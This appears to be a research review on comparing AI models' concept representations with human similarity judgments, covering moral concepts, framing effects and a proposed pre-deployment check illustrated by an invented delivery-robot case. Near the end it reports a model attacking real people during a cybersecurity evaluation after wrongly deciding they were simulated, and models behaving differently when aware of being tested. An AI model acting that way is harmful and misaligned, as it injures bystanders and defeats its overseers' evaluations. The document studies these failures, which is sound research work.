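| What the model should separate | Opposed moral categories, and typical from less typical cases | One moral foundation from the others, or from social convention |
| Human standard | Judgments of everyday behavior | Labels on Reddit posts |
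| Evidence of success | Relations among representations resemble relations among judgments | Scores differ along a direction chosen to separate the groups |

Yu and colleagues started from scenarios that describe violations, such as one person hurting or betraying another. Their directions therefore compare one kind of wrong only with other kinds, never with right. A model could distinguish cruelty from betrayal and still place cruelty next to kindness, because texts about cruelty and kindness mention the same people, injuries and feelings. Such a model would pass the test in the right-hand column and fail the one on the left.

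The measures would disagree even if both groups had studied the same contrast, because a method that looks for the best direction can detect a distinction that accounts for very little of the representation. In the wallet example, the second number separates the right act from the wrong one perfectly, but an overall comparison would find almost no difference between them. A model's similarities before and after a linear probe differ in the same way. This suggests that the models' representations contain much of the moral information, but that it has little weight in them.

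Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found this mixed arrangement in three open models. The study trained a separate probe for each of six foundations (the usual five plus liberty) to tell moral sentences from matched neutral ones, then compared the probes' directions. The average cosine similarity between directions was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a similar set of non-moral concepts. The models thus had something like a general representation of moral content, along with a distinct direction for each foundation.

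Moral psychologists expect care, fairness and liberty to form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of these groups. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which belong to different groups in the theory. But there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match with the theory would have had a one-in-ten chance of being a coincidence, and the test could not have confirmed the theory at the usual 5 percent level.

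*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* examined 13 open models and six moral systems, such as utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences. Each system had its own direction, but researchers could often substitute one direction for another and get a similar effect on the model's judgments. Probes trained on one moral system can fail on examples from another. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) found that probes trained on deontology (the ethics of duties and rules) partly carried over to examples about virtue, while probes trained on commonsense morality failed badly on examples about justice.

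The findings on the effect of training are harder to reconcile. Li and colleagues report that the faults persist across stages of alignment, whereas Yu and colleagues found that alignment training changes the moral directions, sometimes considerably. These findings can both be true if training changes the structure of a model's moral concepts without bringing it closer to the structure of people's. The Qwen model, in which all five separations shrank, fits this explanation, but the Llama model's gains for care fit it less well. Running both measures on the same models and sentences would show how much the findings actually conflict.

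### Information that a model has but does not use

A moral distinction inside a model matters for safety only if it affects what the model does. In *Decoded but Unused*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the same information had no effect in one version of a model and a large effect in another.

They took 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote sympathetic, condemning and neutral versions of each event. They then asked the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B whether the actions were justified, and measured each verdict by comparing the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next word.

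| | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy in telling sympathetic from condemning versions | 92% | 97% |
| Change in the Yes-minus-No score | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Cosine between framing and verdict directions (layer 25) | 0.04 | 0.31 |

A linear probe could detect the framing almost equally well in both the untuned and tuned models. The framing had no measurable effect on the untuned model's verdict, but in the tuned model the sympathetic framing raised the score by 12.18, which multiplies the odds of "Yes" over "No" by about 195,000. The last row suggests that this happened because tuning brought the direction that represented framing closer to the one that determined the verdict. Before tuning, the two were almost at right angles.

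The team also copied the tuned model's activations at layer 20 from the condemning version into the sympathetic one, which moved the verdict 89 percent of the way toward condemnation. Copying in the other direction moved it 52 percent of the way. Ten attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) accounted for 59 percent of the effect of framing, while disabling ten random heads had almost no effect.

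*Decoded but Unused* also reports that framing shifted the verdicts of all ten instruction-tuned models tested, which came from three families. But it compares only one model before and after instruction tuning. A model without this tuning may not treat "Yes" or "No" as an answer to the question, just as small language models did badly on prompted triplets despite having human-like representations. Its verdict would then stay the same however much moral information it used in other tasks.

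People's moral judgments also depend on how a story is told, and the study didn't collect human answers to the same versions, so the result doesn't show that the tuned model was wrong to respond to framing. In 17 of the 100 dilemmas, the sympathetic version didn't help, and 15 of those were narrated by someone who had done something plainly wrong. In those cases the model's verdict depended more on the act than on the narrator's excuses, as most people would probably want.

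A disagreement map made from activations might therefore show a moral distinction that the model doesn't use when it answers, or miss one that it does use. In *Shingeki no Features*, a related study of Gemma 3 4B with 40 dilemmas, cosine similarity failed to detect the framing, but probes detected it with up to 80 percent accuracy after the researchers controlled for writing style. Pushing the activations along the average framing direction closed less than 5 percent of the gap in verdicts, a much weaker effect than Yu and colleagues obtained by steering.

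### Moral word associations

The studies of activations reveal little about which of models' moral concepts differ from people's. Questionnaires are one way to find out. *Differences in the Moral Foundations* (2025) compared models' answers with those of a nationally representative sample of people and found that the differences grew as the models became more capable. But models' training data may include published questionnaires and the socially acceptable answers to them.

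Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations*, studied moral values through word associations instead of asking about morality. In a word-association test, a person sees a cue word and names the first words that come to mind. The team used answers from about 90,000 English speakers to more than 12,000 cues, with 100 people per cue. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each cue 100 times with the same instructions, and set its randomness high enough that its answers varied about as much as people's.

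They made one network of words from people's answers and another from Llama's, with stronger links between words that more often brought each other to mind. They then gave 626 words a starting score from a moral dictionary, +1 for virtues and −1 for vices on each of the five foundations, and spread the scores through the network by repeating

Fₜ₊₁ = αSFₜ + (1 − α)F₀

F₀ holds the starting scores, Fₜ the scores after t steps, and S the strengths of the links, adjusted for how many links each word has. The constant α sets how much of a word's score comes from its neighbors. In a network of two linked words, one starting at 1 and the other at 0, an α of 0.75 gives final scores of 0.57 and 0.43, so the word that started with no moral score gets one from its neighbor.

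The most positive words were largely the same in both networks, and many were religious, such as "church" and "priest". The most negative words differed, with people's list including "disgusting", "vomit" and "dirty", and Llama's including "prejudice", "cheating" and "discrimination". For the most negative words, 66 percent of people's associations were emotional, compared with 55 percent of Llama's, and people's were also more often concrete. Similarly, in the studies of ordinary objects, language models gave less weight than people to how things look and feel.

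Some of these differences may not concern morality. "Pride" was among people's most distinctive answers to "prejudice", presumably because of Jane Austen's novel. The propagated scores are also only a rough guide to moral judgment, since their correlation with a separate crowdsourced dictionary of moral words was 0.28 for people's network and 0.29 for Llama's.

Other differences show why people's associations are a doubtful standard for moral concepts. Llama's network gave some words, including "immigrant" and "homosexual", much more positive scores than people's network did. Making Llama's associations more human-like would mean making these two more negative, and few developers would consider that an improvement. It is also harder to decide whose judgments should count for moral concepts than for concepts like lizards and ferns. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models' and people's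 judgments on 1,618 real-life dilemmas and found that models reproduced people's judgments only where most people agreed. Where people are divided, a developer has to decide whether the model should reflect the division or take a side.

The disagreement over physical and emotional harm is more likely to be a flaw. Xiang and colleagues warn that a model without people's grounded associations might misjudge how severe a harm is, even if it answers direct questions correctly. They studied a single small model and leave the link to behavior for future research. Researchers could test this link by collecting situations that people rate as equally serious, some involving bodily harm and others unfair treatment, and checking whether the model responds less urgently to the bodily harm.

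## How a check before deployment would work

A full check for conceptual defects before release is still only a design, though researchers have used its steps separately. No published study seems to have used a map of human–model disagreement to predict a failure that testers then confirmed. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that similarity tests could uncover spurious associations in language models, but leave this to future work.

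The closest precedent compares a model with another model instead of with people. In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) tried to predict image generators' mistakes without running the generators. Many generators use CLIP to read their prompts, so two prompts that CLIP represents similarly should produce similar pictures. The team searched two collections of sentences for pairs that CLIP represented as nearly identical but a second language model represented as different, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". GPT-4 then described the patterns in these pairs and wrote new pairs that fit those patterns.

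GPT-4 found 14 patterns, including a failure to register negation. Five image generators erred on 80 percent of the new pairs, compared with 20.5 percent for a baseline. Language models that had to guess CLIP's weaknesses without seeing the pairs named only two of the 14, which shows that the similarity comparison had supplied information. A check based on human judgments would replace the second model with people, and nobody knows yet whether it would predict failures equally well.

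### Choosing concepts and items

The first step is to list the concepts for which a model's grouping mistakes could hurt someone. For a chatbot, these might include consent and self-harm, and for an agent that works on a company's computers, authorization. Suppose a firm plans to release a delivery robot that crosses roads by itself, steered by a model trained on pictures and text. (The robot and all the results for it are invented.) The firm's list should include "pedestrian", because the robot may fail to give way to some pedestrians if its model groups them with objects.

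The firm collects photographs of 200 kinds of things the robot could encounter. Twelve of these are pedestrians: three kinds of people walking normally, three carrying or pushing something bulky, three using wheelchairs and three in costume. VICE drops any dimension that applies to fewer than five items, so two or three examples would not be enough. The set also needs borderline cases that are not pedestrians, such as statues, shop mannequins and empty wheelchairs.

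Ordinary photographs can hide a flaw. In their 2023 survey, Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that features such as shape and texture go together in natural pictures, so two systems can seem to agree while relying on different features. They recommend using both natural and controlled pictures. If most pedestrians in the firm's pictures are on pavements and most shopping trolleys are in car parks, the firm should add pictures with the backgrounds swapped.

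### Collecting the answers

The relevant people here are those who will share the road with the robot, including wheelchair users. Some of the triplets they judge are drawn at random from all 200 kinds, because the firm needs random triplets to infer the concept dimensions. But random triplets seldom test the boundary of a single concept. Of the 1,313,400 possible triplets, only 12,408 contain exactly two of the 12 pedestrians, so a random set of 45,900 would include about 430 such triplets. The firm therefore adds 800 boundary triplets, 200 for each group of pedestrians, and has five people answer each one. A typical boundary triplet shows a wheelchair user, a man walking and a shopping trolley.

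The firm then measures the model's similarity judgments in two ways, since prompted answers and internal similarities often differ. It computes cosine similarities from the layer that feeds the robot's steering. It also asks the model the same question that people saw, shuffling the order of the pictures.

The firm should leave out the linear probe at this stage. Such flexible fitting made models hard to tell apart in simulations by Avitan and Golan, so it could hide the human–model disagreement the firm is looking for. The probe becomes useful later, when the firm has to choose a repair.

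### The map and the ranking

The table shows the invented results for pedestrians. Each figure is the percentage of triplets on which an answer matches the majority's. The first column of results gives one person's agreement with the other four.

| Pedestrians | One person | Model, internal | Model, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking normally | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Carrying or pushing something | 90 | 84 | 91 |
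| Using a wheelchair | 92 | 58 | 90 |
| In costume | 71 | 55 | 69 |

The model can identify a wheelchair user as a pedestrian when asked, but the layer that steers the robot often groups wheelchair users with wheeled objects. The score for wheelchair users is 58 percent, based on 200 triplets. Its 95 percent interval, corrected for 40 comparisons across the whole map, runs from 47 to 69 percent, far below the human figure. The interval for people carrying things runs from 76 to 92 percent, so the difference from the human figure there could be due to chance.

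People disagree fairly often about the costumes, so the model's low score there is harder to interpret. Gaps on triplets with a clear human answer should be investigated first, because human disagreement can't explain them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports such gaps. The classifiers' agreement with people stayed near chance even for images that all ten participants had put in the same category. On judgments that people felt certain about, the models averaged 48.0 to 52.6 percent agreement, while the lowest estimate of the noise ceiling was 92.6 percent.

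The firm can then multiply each gap by how often the robot will encounter that case and how bad an error would be. Suppose an error is equally bad for all pedestrians, and the robot encounters a wheelchair user at one crossing in 200, someone carrying or pushing a bulky object at one in 50, and someone in costume at one in 10,000. The products are 34 × 0.005 = 0.17 for wheelchair users, 6 × 0.02 = 0.12 for people with bulky objects, and 16 × 0.0001 = 0.0016 for people in costume. People in costume rank last even though their gap is the second largest.

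These products are only a rough guide to what to test first, because a gap in similarity is not the probability of a collision. Weighting by frequency also gives low priority to any small group of people, even if each of them faces great danger. A firm that cares about the risk to each person should make a second ranking that leaves out the frequencies.

### From a gap to a behavioral test

Before designing a test, researchers can look for the feature that misleads the model. Mahner and colleagues made heatmaps of the parts of a picture that raised its value on a given dimension, and used an image generator to create pictures with very high values. If the heatmaps for wheelchair users highlight the wheels, the test should include wheelchairs whose wheels are hidden. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) describes removing concepts from inside a vision-language model to find which ones cause a wrong answer.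 In one case, the researchers removed concepts related to sitting.

Next, the firm writes down its prediction that the robot will fail to give way to wheelchair users more often than to people walking. It runs 1,000 simulated crossings with each group, matched for speed, position and lighting. The robot fails 40 times with wheelchair users and six times with people walking. The difference is 3.4 percentage points, give or take 1.3, so the grouping counts as a conceptual defect. If the two rates had been about the same, the gap on the map would have been harmless for this use.

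Prompted answers can't replace this kind of test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently attacked even in simulations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A similarity test that relied on prompted answers might have found nothing wrong with the model's concept of harm.

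The firm should also run behavioral tests on some concepts for which the map shows no gap. Otherwise it can't tell whether the map predicts failures or the robot just fails at many things. Suppose it tests ten flagged concepts and ten others, and finds failures in six of the flagged concepts and one of the others. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 6 percent of the time, so 20 concepts might not be enough to show that the map predicts failures. Several developers could pool their results, provided they all recorded their predictions beforehand.

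### Repair and retest

If a linear probe closes the gap for wheelchair users, retraining on human-like similarities may be enough. If it doesn't, the firm probably needs more pictures of wheelchair users.

Repairing one concept can make a model worse at something else. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) collected pairs of pictures that CLIP represents as nearly identical (cosine similarity above 0.95) but DINOv2 represents as quite different (below 0.6). The researchers then mixed DINOv2's representations into a chat model that had relied on CLIP. As they increased DINOv2's share, the model got worse at following instructions, though it got better at recognizing visual details until the share reached about three quarters. Interleaving the two sets of representations instead of adding them together avoided most of this loss. After a repair, a firm needs to repeat the whole map and the other behavioral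 tests, because testing only the repaired concept would miss such a side effect.

The retest also needs new pictures. *un²CLIP* (2025) is a precedent for repairing a representation and testing it again. It describes a way of training CLIP further that raised CLIP's average score on a benchmark of nine visual patterns with 15 image pairs each. But the benchmark includes these pairs because the original CLIP confused them, so almost any change to CLIP would probably raise its score a little.

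Suppose the firm adds training pictures, and the internal score on new wheelchair triplets then rises from 58 to 86 percent while failures fall from 40 to 9 per 1,000 crossings. The repair has worked, although the extra pictures might have helped the robot in some way unrelated to similarity. If the score rises but failures stay at 40, the bad grouping was probably not causing them.

### What it would cost

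Studdiford and colleagues use a rule of thumb for the number of random triplets that a reliable map requires:

n × d × log₂(n)

Here n is the number of items and d is the number of dimensions. With 200 items and 30 dimensions, the rule gives 200 × 30 × 7.64, or about 45,900 answers. At the THINGS average of 381 answers per person, this would take about 120 people. Estimating a noise ceiling as the THINGS team did, with 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets, would add 25,000 answers and require about 66 more people. The boundary triplets for pedestrians add 4,000 answers, and each further concept on the list would add another 4,000.

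The firm needs about 75,000 usable answers in total for the robot. If it has to discard 15 percent, as the THINGS team did, it must collect about 88,000. At three seconds each, these take 73 hours and cost about $1,100 at $15 an hour. Written scenarios that take 15 seconds each would cost about $5,500.

The rule gives only an order of magnitude. The formula that guarantees good predictions from VICE yields a worst-case figure of about 480,000 answers with the same settings. With 45,900 answers, each item would appear about 690 times, nearly six times as often as in the smallest THINGS sample on which VICE still predicted well. The firm can hold back a fifth of the answers, as Studdiford and colleagues did when fitting their maps, and keep collecting until predictions of the held-back answers stop improving.

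Even several times this amount would be small compared with the cost of developing a robot. The simulated crossings, the repairs and the time of any specialists needed for judgments would probably cost far more than the triplets.

### What the check would miss

The check's most serious weakness is that it covers only the concepts on the list. Tong and colleagues had no list, but their results still depended on which sentences they searched. Only one of their two collections revealed that CLIP confuses past and future events, and only the other revealed its trouble with numbers. The AISI incident shows how hard it is to list every concept that matters. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. A developer worried about hacking would probably have listed authorization and harm, but might not have thought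 to include the difference between a real person and a simulated one.

Abstract concepts may also be a poor fit for triplets. Whether a patient has consented depends on what the doctor explained, whether the patient understood it and whether anyone applied pressure, so each item has to be a short scene. Suppose one patient signs a form after a full explanation, another signs while heavily sedated, and a third shakes her head and gets the treatment anyway. Some people will group the two who signed, and others will group the two who did not validly consent. Naming consent in the question would settle which comparison people make, but the test would then no longer show whether consent affects the model's judgments when the question doesn't mention it. The figure of 30 dimensions also comes from everyday objects, and if moral scenes need 60, the test will need twice as many answers.

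Agreement can also hide a flaw if the model makes the same choices as people for different reasons. The robot's model might match people on ordinary walkers only because it groups things that stand on pavements. The pictures with swapped backgrounds guard against this, since a model that relies on the pavement will do much worse on them.

The model may also notice that it is being tested and answer prompts differently from how it acts in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Anthropic's internal readings for Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts but, as cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company gave little indication of how the model's behavior changed.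 A question about a trolley and a wheelchair, mixed in with thousands about other objects, probably won't alert the model, but a series of scenes about self-harm is much easier to recognize as a safety test.

### Other ways to find flaws

A more direct approach is to collect questions that people find easy and models get wrong. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started with failures that people had posted on social media, sorted them into 23 basic skills and wrote new questions for each skill. A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to judge it simple, easy for people without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to fail. The benchmark has 544 questions in groups of four close variants.

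Every question in such a collection starts from an observed error, so nobody has to show separately that a disagreement affects behavior. This is a strong advantage over a disagreement map for a developer who wants a list of things to fix soon. But a flaw enters the collection only if someone has noticed it or thought to ask about it, and a dangerous flaw may not be surprising. For example, if a robot were slightly too slow to stop for wheelchair users, nobody who saw a single crossing would be shocked. Google DeepMind is trying to widen the search with a three-week public contest that offers $50,000 in prizes for finding more such tasks, as Rojas reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (2026).

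On the exam, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. The firm should therefore repeat each simulated crossing in the behavioral tests with small changes. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers from all 18 models, so mistakes about pictures remain a common weakness several years after the CLIP studies.

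Comparing two models' representations directly, as Tong and colleagues did, requires no human answers until the end. It can cover millions of pictures or sentences and focus on one use. When the team restricted the search to sentences relevant to self-driving cars, it found five patterns of failure, and CLIP also confused an average of 87.5 percent of the new pairs written from them. *Eyes Wide Shut?* used its pictures to pose 300 simple questions. People answered 95.7 percent of them correctly, while most of the chat models tested at the time did worse than guessing. Two models built on CLIP tended to fail on the same kinds of visual detail as CLIP (a correlation above 0.7), which suggests that flaws in a representation carry over to systems that use it. But the comparison covered only nine kinds of detail, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

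Comparing models with each other can't reveal a flaw they share. If CLIP and DINOv2 both placed wheelchair users near shopping trolleys, the models would agree, but people's answers would reveal the problem. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe studies that combine the two approaches by finding the items on which models disagree most and then testing those items on people. The robot firm could compare several models on a million street scenes and show its participants the few thousand that the models disagree on most, to include some of the pedestrians that nobody had thought to list.
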